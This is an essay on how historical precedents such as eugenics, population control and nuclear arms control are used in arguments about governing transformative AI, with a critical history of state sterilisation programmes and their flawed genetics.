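# Eugenics, population control and other historical precedents in debates over governing transformative AI

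## Which histories are invoked, and how to test an argument from history

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would rival that of the industrial revolution. Because the term is defined by effect, a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Two related terms are defined by ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds them. Some researchers think such systems carry an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others expect enormous wealth from them, and still others think both ideas distract from the harm AI already does.

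Nobody has governed a technology like transformative AI before, so people debating how to do it draw on the past. They often cite population-scale interventions, which are deliberate measures meant to change the bodies, numbers or behaviour of a whole population. Eugenics is the best known, and others include population control, mass vaccination and schemes to make people cleverer or better behaved. These precedents appeal because in many of them a fairly small group with expert knowledge set out to change the lives of a great many people who had little say, which is also how critics see the building of AGI.

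In 2026 the dispute over governing AI is largely about speed. Employees and heads of AI laboratories have called for a slower pace, while the US government has resisted binding limits. The positions behind the dispute are older. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three of them, using one manifesto for each, which is a small sample but gives a useful overview. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to wipe out humanity, and it wants an international halt or strict regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen holds that more technology can solve every material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on the people existing systems harm and defends their right to refuse such systems.

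People on all sides use history, and they sometimes use the same history for opposite ends. The main cases are these:

| History | Conclusion about AI that people draw from it |
|---|---|
| Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children | The pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics and shares its faults; or, humanity gave up eugenics and can therefore give up AGI |
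| Human cloning, and germline editing (changing DNA so that descendants inherit the change) | Scientists and governments can hold back a tempting technology |
| Population control, meaning state measures to lower the number of births, from persuasion to force | Forecasts of catastrophe can lead to cruel emergency measures and then prove wrong |
| Mass vaccination, and medical experiments on people | There are standards of consent for exposing people to risk, and AI developers should meet them |
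| Human intelligence amplification, or making people more intelligent by biological or technical means | People should become cleverer before, or instead of, building machines that outthink them |
| Moral enhancement, or altering people's motives by technical means so that they act better | People need better motives before they can safely hold very powerful technology |
| Nuclear weapons | States can contain a dangerous technology by controlling what it takes to make it |

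Each row raises two questions of legitimacy, one about whether the past intervention was justified and the other about whether it is fair to use it as an argument about AI. The answers can differ, because an argument may be sound even if it draws on a shameful episode, or bad even if it draws on a public health success.

### Five jobs for a precedent

A precedent can at least show that something is possible. A single real counterexample, however unusual, refutes the claim that humanity never gives up a useful technology. The example counts only if people wanted the technology, it worked or was close to working, and they gave it up by choice, since dropping something useless isn't evidence of restraint. Even then, it doesn't show that restraint is likely, or that anyone could manage it under heavier pressure.

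A warning claims more: that a course of action once led to harm and could do so again. Anyone making it has to explain how the action caused the harm, not just show that the harm came afterwards, and show that the same process could occur with AI. The philosopher Toby Ord did this with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Soviet spies infiltrated the project despite the security at Los Alamos. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Ord concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system. They could not count on secrecy to give them enough time, because key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Because this mechanism is explicit, a sceptic can check whether AI laboratories guard their ideas better than Los Alamos did.

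Some arguments use the past as data. "Most predicted catastrophes never came" is a claim about a base rate, which is how often something happens within a set of past cases, called a reference class. Anyone making such an argument has to set the rule for which cases belong before counting them, and then count the cases that weaken the argument as well as those that support it. The hardest part is choosing the class, because AGI could be one more frightening forecast, one more general-purpose technology or one more arms race, and each class would give a different base rate. A single case can't establish a base rate. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early attempts to put the atomic bomb under international control, raise this problem about their own study because it has a sample of one.

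Claiming that the AGI project descends from eugenics is different from comparing the two. A claim of descent means that ideas, money or people passed from one to the other, and the evidence for that lies in citations, letters, funders and careers. Similarity is not enough, because two movements can arrive at the same idea independently. Even proven descent does not discredit a project by itself. Astronomy developed alongside astrology, and nobody thinks less of it for that. To criticize the AGI project for its ancestry, one must also show that it inherited what was wrong with eugenics.

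A historical precedent is hardest to use as the source of a rule. Lawyers use precedents this way every day, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates what this requires with a set of British cases. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness would do harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents first. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and even knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the rule covered the lift and not the crane because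 the reasoning depended on whether the injured person had a chance to examine the product first. So anyone who wants to borrow a rule from history for AI has to know that the rule worked, why it worked, and whether the same conditions hold now.

Not everyone would apply so strict a test. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she defends them against the common objection that the two technologies are too different. In her view, the comparison is often used for purposes that don't require close similarity. It provides concepts for thinking about strategic rivalry, shows what will not work, and makes bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. Her defence is strongest for bold proposals, because there the comparison only has to show that something is possible. It is also fair to count finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI as a lesson.

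Arguments that borrow a concept from history are harder to test. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals hold back from a bid for superintelligence because each could cripple the other's AI infrastructure. The term can describe that situation even if AI is nothing like a bomb, but a forecast that rivals would hold back is justified only if the causes of nuclear restraint also operate among AI developers, and the name is no evidence that they do.

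### Judging the step from past to present

Aristotle gives an example of an argument from history that could appear in a modern foreign-policy debate. The war against the Phocians was an evil for the Thebans, so fighting one's neighbours is an evil. It would therefore be an evil for the Athenians to fight the Thebans, who are their neighbours. The argument depends almost entirely on the general claim that fighting one's neighbours is an evil. One war does little to support that claim, and a speaker who is in a hurry or being clever can leave it out.

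In modern terms, an argument from history starts from a source case, the past event, and draws a conclusion about a target case, the present question. Because the two cases share some known features, the arguer infers that the target case also has a further feature of the source case. In his work on probability, John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The obvious way to judge the argument is to list both and see which list is longer.

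Counting the similarities between two cases does not work as a test of an argument from history. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid listed what other planets have in common with the Earth: they orbit the sun and take their light from it, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabited them. Everything on the list was true, but Reid had no explanation of how any of it related to life, and a list twice as long would not have supplied one.

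The philosopher of science Mary Hesse addressed this in 1966 by setting out the two cases in parallel columns. The rows show the similarities between the cases, while each column shows the connections between features within a case, which Reid was missing. Hesse then set three conditions for a good analogical argument in science. The cases must share observable properties, the shared features must be causally related to the feature that the argument carries over, and no one can have shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causes of the source case. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. That analogy failed the last condition after they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

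Hesse's conditions are probably too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. He knew of no causal connection between these properties and the attraction to points, only a strong correlation, but his prediction was still reasonable. A more serious problem is that Hesse asks which features are essential without asking what the argument is for, when a difference that defeats one conclusion can be irrelevant to another.

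Paul Bartha's 2010 account requires two things of an argument from analogy. The first, which he calls prior association, is a clear connection in the source case between the features that the two cases share and the further feature that the argument carries over. The second, potential for generalisation, is a reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. A disanalogy is a difference between the cases that bears on the conclusion. It is critical, and defeats the argument, when it removes something the connection depends on. A single difference may therefore be enough to defeat an argument, as with the crane, even if many others are harmless.

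*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, a later philosophical paper, criticizes Bartha's approach for relying on a list of qualitative criteria. John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can work and thinks the strength of each analogy depends on particular facts about the case. Both criticisms matter for anyone who hopes to score analogies on a scale. Bartha's approach is still useful for policy arguments because it helps identify which facts to look up.

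Hesse and Bartha were writing about science and mathematics, where the connection is a cause, a correlation or a proof. In arguments about eugenics or medical experiments, the connection is usually a moral reason, but the procedure is the same. Suppose somebody says that building superintelligence without asking the public is wrong because experimenting on patients without asking them was wrong. Whether the analogy holds depends on what made the experiments wrong. If they were wrong because researchers imposed a serious risk on people who had not agreed to it, it hardly matters that the researchers were doctors or that the patients were few. If part of the reason was that the researchers could easily have asked, the number of people matters, because nobody can get individual consent from everyone alive. People who disagree about this analogy are disagreeing about why the experiments were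 wrong.

It also matters how much the conclusion claims. Showing that a conclusion is probably true is harder than showing that it is worth taking seriously. Darwin reasoned from the breeding of domestic animals to natural selection, but he said the analogy made his hypothesis probable only in a very slight degree, and he then looked for other evidence. Similarly, most arguments about AI from a single historical episode give only slight support to their conclusions until there is other evidence.

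All this comes down to five tests:

1. Is the story true? Find out what happened, who did it, and whether historians agree.
2. Which of the five jobs is the precedent doing, and does the conclusion claim more than that job can support?
3. What is the link? State the cause, or the moral reason, that connects the shared features with the outcome in the source case.
4. Does the link carry over to AI? Look for a difference at exactly that point. Other differences can wait.
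5. Which other histories share the same feature, and did they turn out the same way?

The test changes slightly when an argument claims that one movement descends from another. The link is then the way an idea or a fault passed from the earlier movement to the later one, and "carrying over" means that the later movement actually has it.

### Why weak comparisons persuade

Evidence suggests that people don't reliably dismiss unsound historical comparisons, which makes it more important to test them. In two of the three studies in the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated hypothetical players. Players whose descriptions compared them with a current professional in the same position got higher ratings, even though the comparison was irrelevant to how good they were.

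In Gilovich's other study, 42 political science undergraduates recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis. The description included irrelevant details that recalled either Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, or the Vietnam War, and these details influenced what the students recommended. People usually take Munich to mean that one should confront an aggressor early, and Vietnam to mean that one should stay out. The samples were small, and the students faced no consequences for getting an imaginary crisis wrong.

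Officials facing real crises may not do much better. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He argued that historical comparisons shaped those decisions and were not just used to justify them. The most influential comparison was with the Korean War, which suggested that American force could save the South but, because China had entered that war, that the force should increase gradually. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected unsuccessfully that South Vietnam was not South Korea and that the French defeat in Indochina was the better guide. Because nobody can test what President Johnson would have decided without the Korean precedent, Khong had to infer its influence from the records and from how well the comparison fits the option Johnson chose. This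 evidence is circumstantial, though it concerns decisions with serious consequences.

Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. They fall into five groups: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge) and what it brings about (pollution, a revolution). Each comparison directs policymakers to different problems. Treating AI as a product makes product-safety law seem the natural way to govern it, although that law does not deal with risks that arise during development. Treating AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons draws attention to races between states.

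Maas argues that such comparisons have an effect at five stages, influencing, for example, which inventions attract engineers and money and how courts read a statute. His examples from earlier technologies are more convincing than the others because their outcomes are known. For over a decade, the US military described "cyberspace" as another domain of war, alongside land, sea, air and space, and this supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command.

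Maas also reports a 2011 experiment in which comparisons had a limited effect on people's judgement. Participants who read a description of crime as a beast tended to recommend law-and-order measures, while those who read of crime as a virus put more emphasis on public-health measures. A majority of both groups still favoured law and order, though it was smaller in the virus group. None of these experiments was about AI, so they don't show how far a mention of eugenics or the bomb would change anyone's view of AI policy.

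### A worked example: uranium, weights and chips

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is among the most common in the field, and its most practical version is a good exercise in testing an argument from history. According to this argument, states slowed the spread of the bomb by controlling a scarce material, and the advanced chips that developers use to train AI are also scarce, so states can control AI by controlling chips. Similarly, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that the world might need a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

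The historical part holds up fairly well. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews the record on nuclear proliferation. Some American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly on the bomb for the foreseeable future, but it ended with the Soviet test of 1949. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of states have since become able to build or acquire them, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. But the Atoms for Peace initiative, which spread civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation, and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

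The argument borrows a rule, so its strength depends on why that rule worked. On Vermeer's account, it worked because controls came to concentrate on things that inspectors can find: fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), weapons tests and delivery systems. Fissile material is a physical bottleneck, because nobody can build a bomb without it, however much physics they know. Governments also tried to keep secrets, but Vermeer does not credit secrecy with the rule's success, because a lost secret could not be recovered and a determined state could repeat the research without stealing anything.

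Whether the bottleneck carries over depends on the part of AI in question. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which are stored in a file. Somebody who steals the file can copy it almost for free, and the owner still has the original. Inspectors cannot count copies the way they count kilograms of uranium. Because of this critical difference, Vermeer warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

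Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, argue that because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, they give governments leverage over AI that data and algorithms cannot. Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms control, thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checks that nuclear inspectors have carried out successfully, provided that the effort focuses on things like chips and that somebody develops the methods in time. But Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also concede that releasing a model's weights, which has no real nuclear parallel, could undo hardware controls, because people who receive the weights can use the model without having had the chips to train it.

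The remaining test is to look for other histories with the same features. Vermeer compares four technologies on the traits that seem to have mattered for governing them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
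| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

(The entries for genetic engineering describe the field around the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for recombinant DNA research. The "No" for military uses would need a lot of qualification today.)

Encryption complicates the nuclear comparison. The US government restricted the export of strong encryption, but the motivated users it worried about got hold of it anyway, and American software firms lost business to foreign competitors. Standards bodies also left room for deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023. If dangerous AI turns out to be cheap to make on ordinary computers, it will resemble encryption, and Vermeer suggests that aggressive controls would then do more harm than good. Parts of the nuclear model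 may fit if dangerous AI stays expensive and depends on hardware that governments can monitor.

The argument from nuclear history therefore holds only in a narrower form. As long as training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, states have a decent chance of finding out who is training them and setting limits. Once such a model's weights have leaked or its developer has released them, encryption is a better precedent than uranium. How long the narrower argument will hold depends on the cost of training, which can't be predicted from nuclear history.

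Critics of the comparison usually also point out that private companies lead in AI, that it moves faster, and that it has uses throughout the economy. Two of these differences affect whether counting chips would be good policy, though none shows that governments cannot do it. Limits on chips would affect far more ordinary business than limits on plutonium, and the encryption controls show that this burden can be real. Speed matters because institutions take years to build. The IAEA dates from 1957 and the nonproliferation treaty from 1968, 23 years after the first use of the bomb.

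Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how widely people agree about the danger. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that descriptions of an AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those of nuclear war, and doubted that speculative risks could support a strong consensus. Since then, employees and heads of AI laboratories have called for a slower pace. But the US government's resistance to binding limits suggests that there is still no consensus within the government, where it would matter most.

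The same nuclear history can also serve as a warning, but here the difficulty comes earlier, in stating how it bears on AI. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the war, would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If secrecy did much of the damage, the lesson is to be more open, but if the Cold War did, perhaps no plan would have worked and the episode has little to teach people drafting one now. It does show that great powers can seriously discuss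 giving up a decisive weapon, but it can't show that they would go through with it, because they didn't.

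## What state eugenics did, and what was wrong with its science

The two arguments about AI that start from eugenics, one about descent and one about restraint, rest on the same historical record. That record doesn't fit the popular beliefs that eugenics was the work of cranks and that it ended because geneticists refuted it or because the Nazis had disgraced it by 1945.

### From Galton to the sterilisation laws

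According to Wilson's *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences* (2024), the English scientist Francis Galton began with two magazine articles in 1865 and a book, *Hereditary Genius*, in 1869. He argued that high achievement runs in families and took this as evidence that people inherit ability. But eminent families also pass on money, schooling and connections, and Galton could not use family trees to separate the effects of these advantages from those of heredity. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His proposals leaned towards "positive" eugenics, which encourages births. In 1865 he imagined a state that would test young people for talent and pay the best couples to marry early.

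"Negative" eugenics, which prevents births, first became law in the United States. Pennsylvania's legislature passed a sterilisation bill in 1905, but the governor vetoed it. Indiana enacted the first sterilisation law in 1907. Wilson counts more than 30 states with compulsory sterilisation laws by the mid-1930s. Historians usually estimate that American states sterilised a little over 60,000 people, about a third of them in California.

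The Nazi government issued its sterilisation law in July 1933, within six months of taking power. Wilson puts the number of people sterilised under it at about 400,000. The law listed medical conditions and named no racial group, and its main targets were Germans whom officials considered defective. In 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill disabled patients. Staff of this programme, known as Aktion T4, gassed about 70,000 people before he halted the gassings in August 1941. Medical staff went on killing patients by starvation and drugs, and historians' estimates of the total exceed 200,000. The Nazis first used gas chambers in T4 and then used them in the Holocaust. Killing disabled people also showed Nazi leaders that mass murder was feasible. But the persecution of the Jews had older roots than eugenics, so it is too simple to call the Holocaust a eugenic programme.

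Sweden, a democracy, passed a sterilisation law in 1934 and widened it in 1941. A government inquiry that reported in 2000 counted about 63,000 operations between 1935 and 1975, in a country of 6 to 8 million people. More than nine in ten were on women. Many of these women wanted the operation, so it is wrong to quote the total as the number of victims, as people often do. The inquiry estimated that the authorities had forced about 21,000 people and pressed another 6,000 into agreeing, and it could not settle some 4,000 further cases.

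Britain, where the movement started, never passed a sterilisation law. Its Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 let the authorities confine people they judged "feeble-minded" indefinitely, which also kept most of them from having children. The Eugenics Society, the main British campaigning body, then pressed for voluntary sterilisation to be made legal. The House of Commons rejected its bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

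### How a programme chose people

A sterilisation case usually began in an institution, such as an asylum, a prison or a "training school for the feeble-minded". The staff knew the inmates, had custody of them, and often had a practical reason to propose sterilisation, since they could then discharge the inmate and stop paying for her keep. In Germany, cases also came from outside institutions, because the law required doctors to report anyone who seemed to have a listed condition.

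North American sterilisation laws named "feeblemindedness" more often than any other trait, followed by insanity, epilepsy and criminality. Some also listed "moral depravity". Wilson finds that about 70% of the traits in these laws concerned mental ability or mental health, which gave psychologists a large role in classifying people. The French psychologist Alfred Binet had devised a test that expressed a child's performance as a mental age. His American translator, Henry Goddard, helped turn it into a ranking of adults. An "idiot" had a mental age of about 2 and an "imbecile" one of 3 to 7. In 1910 Goddard invented the word "moron" for people with a supposedly fixed mental age of 8 to 12. Lewis Terman's later version of the test incorporated the same ranking into the intelligence quotient, or IQ. From the 1920s officials used such tests to select children for sterilisation, including some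 who attended ordinary schools.

Goddard's new "moron" category did most to enlarge the programmes. Almost anyone could have recognised a severe intellectual disability without a test, but this category covered people who could hold a job and raise a family, and whose supposed defect might show only in a test score or a social worker's report.

The procedures for approving sterilization resembled due process. Under Virginia's 1924 law, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1927, the head of an institution petitioned the institution's own board. The inmate received notice, could attend the hearing, and could appeal to the courts. Germany set up special Hereditary Health Courts, each with one judge and two doctors, and a higher court heard appeals. After a final ruling, the police could bring the person to the hospital by force. In Sweden, the National Board of Health decided most cases on written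 applications. The Board could order sterilization without consent for people considered legally incapable of giving it. Everyone else had to consent, but an institution could make consent a condition of release, and doctors could make it a condition of an abortion.

These safeguards did little to protect people. The person appealing already had a label that made her testimony easy to dismiss, and she often lived under the control of the people who wanted her sterilized. The doctors on the German courts accepted the theory behind the law, and the courts approved the great majority of applications. An appeal could correct a mistake, for example by showing that a person's deafness came from illness rather than heredity, but it couldn't challenge the assumption that the state should decide who had children.

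In practice, the programmes mainly affected women and poor people in institutions, and in the United States they disproportionately affected racial minorities. The laws rarely affected wealthy families, because they could care for a relative with the same condition at home, away from officials.

### Respectable support

Many leading geneticists supported the movement. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Britain. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, welcomed delegates to the First International Eugenics Congress in 1912 and later became the first president of the Genetical Society. Reginald Punnett, who succeeded him, had ended an early genetics textbook by declaring that permanent progress was a matter of breeding, not teaching. Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, was also an enthusiast. The Eugenics Society paid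 him a salary early in his career, and he wrote his famous 1918 paper on inheritance in its offices.

Support also came from the left. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, later a Communist, objected to eugenics that protected the rich, but he remained open all his life to a scientific and fairer version. He said science justified many American eugenic measures about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. In 1934, while he was president of the Genetical Society, a member alarmed by Nazi claims about "Jewish blood" proposed letting the society's committee speak publicly on scientific questions of heredity. Haldane sympathised but feared that a protest would split the society, which rejected the motion by ten votes to five.

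Eugenics was contested throughout. The Catholic Church fought it from the beginning, as Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* notes, and asylum doctors in Britain attacked the sterilisation campaign. Elected legislatures debated eugenics, and most American states and the Scandinavian parliaments adopted it, but the British Parliament did not.

### The arithmetic of a hidden gene

Early eugenicists promised quick results. Charles Davenport, then America's leading geneticist, claimed in 1912 that keeping "defectives" apart during their reproductive years would nearly eliminate them in one generation. The historian Diane Paul quotes him in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* as an example of what geneticists believed before they had done the calculations.

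The calculations assume that feeblemindedness is a recessive trait, meaning that a person has it only if they inherit the harmful version of a gene from both parents. Someone who inherits it from only one parent is a healthy carrier. Let q be the frequency of the harmful version, meaning its share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people mate at random, a fraction q² have the condition and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. This is the Hardy–Weinberg rule, which two researchers discovered independently in 1908.

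Now suppose that a government prevents everybody with the condition from having children. The gene survives only in carriers, and in the next generation its frequency falls from q to q/(1 + q). The reciprocal is easier to follow, because 1/q goes up by exactly 1 each generation. Therefore:

generations needed = 1/q(final) − 1/q(start)

| People with the condition | q | 1/q | Carriers for each affected person | Generations needed, starting from 1 in 100 |
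|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.032 | 32 | 61 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 198 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0032 | 316 | 630 | 306 |

Progress slows because, as the condition becomes rarer, healthy carriers hold a larger share of the remaining genes, and sterilisation doesn't reach them. At 25 years to a generation, reducing the condition's frequency from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take more than two thousand years, even if officials never missed a case.

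Punnett published figures of this kind in 1917, with help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Starting from an American estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded, he calculated that it would take over 250 generations (the formula gives 298), or about 8,000 years, to bring the number down to 1 in 100,000. Opponents of sterilisation seized on the result. But Punnett remained a eugenicist and concluded that the authorities needed to find the carriers, about a tenth of the population on his figures, and restrict their reproduction too.

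Fisher replied in 1924. His simplest argument, which Aylward and McGuire (2025) describe in *Defective data*, was that nobody needed to eliminate every case, so the useful number was the reduction in the first few generations. That was 17.4% after one generation and over 40% after three. Both figures follow from the formula above if 1 person in 100 has the condition at the start, so Fisher and Punnett did not disagree about the mathematics.

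The Eugenics Society told readers of *The Lancet* in 1930 that sterilisation would reduce the targeted condition by 17% even on the most unfavourable assumptions. That was an overstatement, because the reduction depends on how common the condition is. If 3 people in 1,000 have it, sterilisation would reduce it by only about 10% in the first generation.

Doctors disputed Fisher's 17% figure based on their experience. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold said that only about 5% of certified "defectives" had a parent who was also certified, so preventing those parents from having children could have prevented at most 5% of cases. This was a fair test of the figure, because if feeblemindedness were a simple recessive trait affecting 1 person in 100, and affected people had as many children as anyone else, about 19% of cases should have had an affected parent. Part of the gap may have come from parents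 who had the condition but were never certified. By the end of 1930 the Society had removed the 17% figure from its pamphlet.

Fisher also rejected two of Punnett's assumptions, including random mating. He thought that feebleminded people tended to have children with each other. If so, more copies of the gene would be in people with the condition, who could be identified and sterilised, and fewer would be in carriers without it. The reasoning is sound, but he took his evidence from Goddard, whose family studies historians have since found to be full of bias, embellishment and fabrication.

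His other objection was that many genes probably contributed to feeblemindedness. Selection on a trait of this kind can act faster, for a reason that animal breeders later put into a short equation, which does not come from Fisher's 1924 article:

R = h²S

S is the difference in average between those who become parents and the whole population. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genes whose effects add up. Everyone has some of the relevant variants, and selection affects all of them slightly at once, so none are hidden from selection in carriers.

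But the equation supports sterilisation programmes less than it seems to, because selection on many genes is fast only if the state stops a large part of the population from having children. If a score has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as IQ tests usually do, and h² is 0.5, then allowing only the top half of a population to reproduce would give an S of 12 points and an R of 6 points in one generation. Sterilising the lowest-scoring 2% would give an S of about 0.7 and an R of less than 0.4.

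Lionel Penrose, a doctor and geneticist who took over Fisher's chair at University College London in 1945, used Fisher's own statistical methods to argue against eugenics. He pointed out that relatives resemble each other partly because they share a home, so studies that attributed all the resemblance to genes had overestimated h². Penrose concluded that a slight improvement in people's surroundings within one generation could easily outweigh any genetic change from differences in birth rates.

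His argument persuaded many geneticists but not all eugenicists. *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, published in the *Eugenics Review* in 1948, shifted the focus from rare conditions caused by one gene to traits influenced by many, which it argued mattered far more to eugenics.

### Three separate faults

The faulty science of eugenics needs to be considered separately from its cruelty, because later technology might correct one fault and leave others in place. Critics often condemn the two together.

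The genetics behind the laws was false. Lawmakers mostly assumed that the traits they listed came from single genes, usually dominant ones, which sterilisation could remove quickly. Wilson finds that Huntington's disease, which Alberta added in 1942, is the only trait listed in the North American laws that works this way. Informed people could have known better quite early. In 1913 David Heron, himself a eugenicist, published an attack on Davenport's Eugenics Record Office. Cain summarises it in *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. Heron accused the Office's field workers of collecting families in a biased way. He also thought the Office's advice that "weakness should marry strength" was dangerous even if its theory was right, since such marriages would produce healthy carriers and hide the defect for generations.

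Eugenicists also classified people badly, a problem that better genetics could not have fixed. Eye colour and blood group are easy to define, but as the Eugenics Archive's *Flaws in Eugenics Research* points out, the traits that interested eugenicists were complex and depended on the observer's judgement. A feebleminded person was in effect someone whom an official called feebleminded. Penrose's survey of patients at Colchester, published in 1938, found many causes, both genetic and environmental, behind that single label. One of the conditions he studied, phenylketonuria, really is recessive, but doctors later learned to prevent most of the harm with a special diet started in infancy, so even a correct label and a correctly identified gene did not show that a child was bound to be disabled.

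Coercion would have been wrong even if the science had been right. Huntington's disease is the clearest test case. One copy of a dominant gene causes it, each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting that gene, and laboratories can now identify it with near certainty. If every carrier remained childless, the disease would almost vanish within a generation. But a state that forced carriers to remain childless would still be taking control of their bodies and one of the most important decisions of their lives for other people's benefit.

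Fisher recognised this objection, at least in part. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a draft letter in which he insisted on the patient's consent to sterilisation. That matters in judging the British campaign, but it doesn't clear Fisher. Consent meant little to a person who could leave an institution only by agreeing to be sterilised. And in 1948 Fisher wrote in support of a German geneticist with Nazi ties, and said the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German stock by eliminating "manifest defectives".

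Still, Aylward and McGuire found that dozens of people, disabled and non-disabled, wrote to the Eugenics Society in the 1930s asking for help in getting themselves or a relative sterilised. The Society arranged and paid for some of the operations. These letters make it hard to treat every operation as an assault, although a request on a relative's behalf is not that relative's consent.

Wilson thinks eugenics has a further problem that consent can't remove. On his reading of psychological research, dividing people into those with more and less valuable traits may itself dehumanise the second group, however they are then treated. If he is right, the objection also applies to private choices such as embryo selection, in which parents use predicted traits to choose an IVF embryo. The research is about how people attribute emotions to outsiders, so it supports his conclusion only indirectly,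 though the objection to force doesn't depend on it.

### How the programmes ended

Germany's programme ended with its defeat in 1945, but programmes elsewhere continued. American states were still sterilising people in the 1960s, and a few continued into the 1970s. Alberta repealed its law in 1972, and Sweden passed a new law in 1975 that required the person's consent. Japan adopted a sterilisation law in 1940, replaced it in 1948, and did not remove the eugenic provisions until 1996. These countries gave up the state's power to impose sterilisation, but the operation remained in wide use as contraception.

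These dates suggest that better genetics did not end eugenics, as Paul argues in detail. By 1910 researchers had proposed that many genes affect a single trait, and Punnett did his calculations in 1917. The laws spread most widely after that, and all the Scandinavian countries, Germany and Japan adopted compulsory sterilisation between 1933 and 1940. Paul suggests that the Depression was one reason, because sterilising inmates and sending them home saved public money. Most of the scientists whose discoveries weakened the case for eugenics were eugenicists themselves, and they adjusted their arguments but continued to support it. Someone who thought that feebleminded people should not have children could see even a slow reduction in their numbers as worthwhile.

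Revulsion at the Nazis made eugenics disreputable for a time but cannot fully explain its decline, although Eugenics Archive explains the decline in the United States that way. Programmes in democracies continued for decades after the war, and in the 1950s and 1960s eminent scientists, including Francis Crick and Linus Pauling, again argued for some control over human reproduction.

Paul attributes the final collapse to the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s. Civil rights campaigners challenged official authority, scandals over medical experiments destroyed trust in doctors to act for their patients, and feminists argued that the state should not interfere in reproduction. This explanation fits the dates much better than the others do, but it is still an inference from timing. Paul acknowledges that she looked mainly at geneticists, whose opinions may not match the public's. She also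 notes that bioethicists replaced scientists in the 1970s as the people journalists consulted about genetics, so the apparent change in opinion may partly reflect whom journalists consulted.

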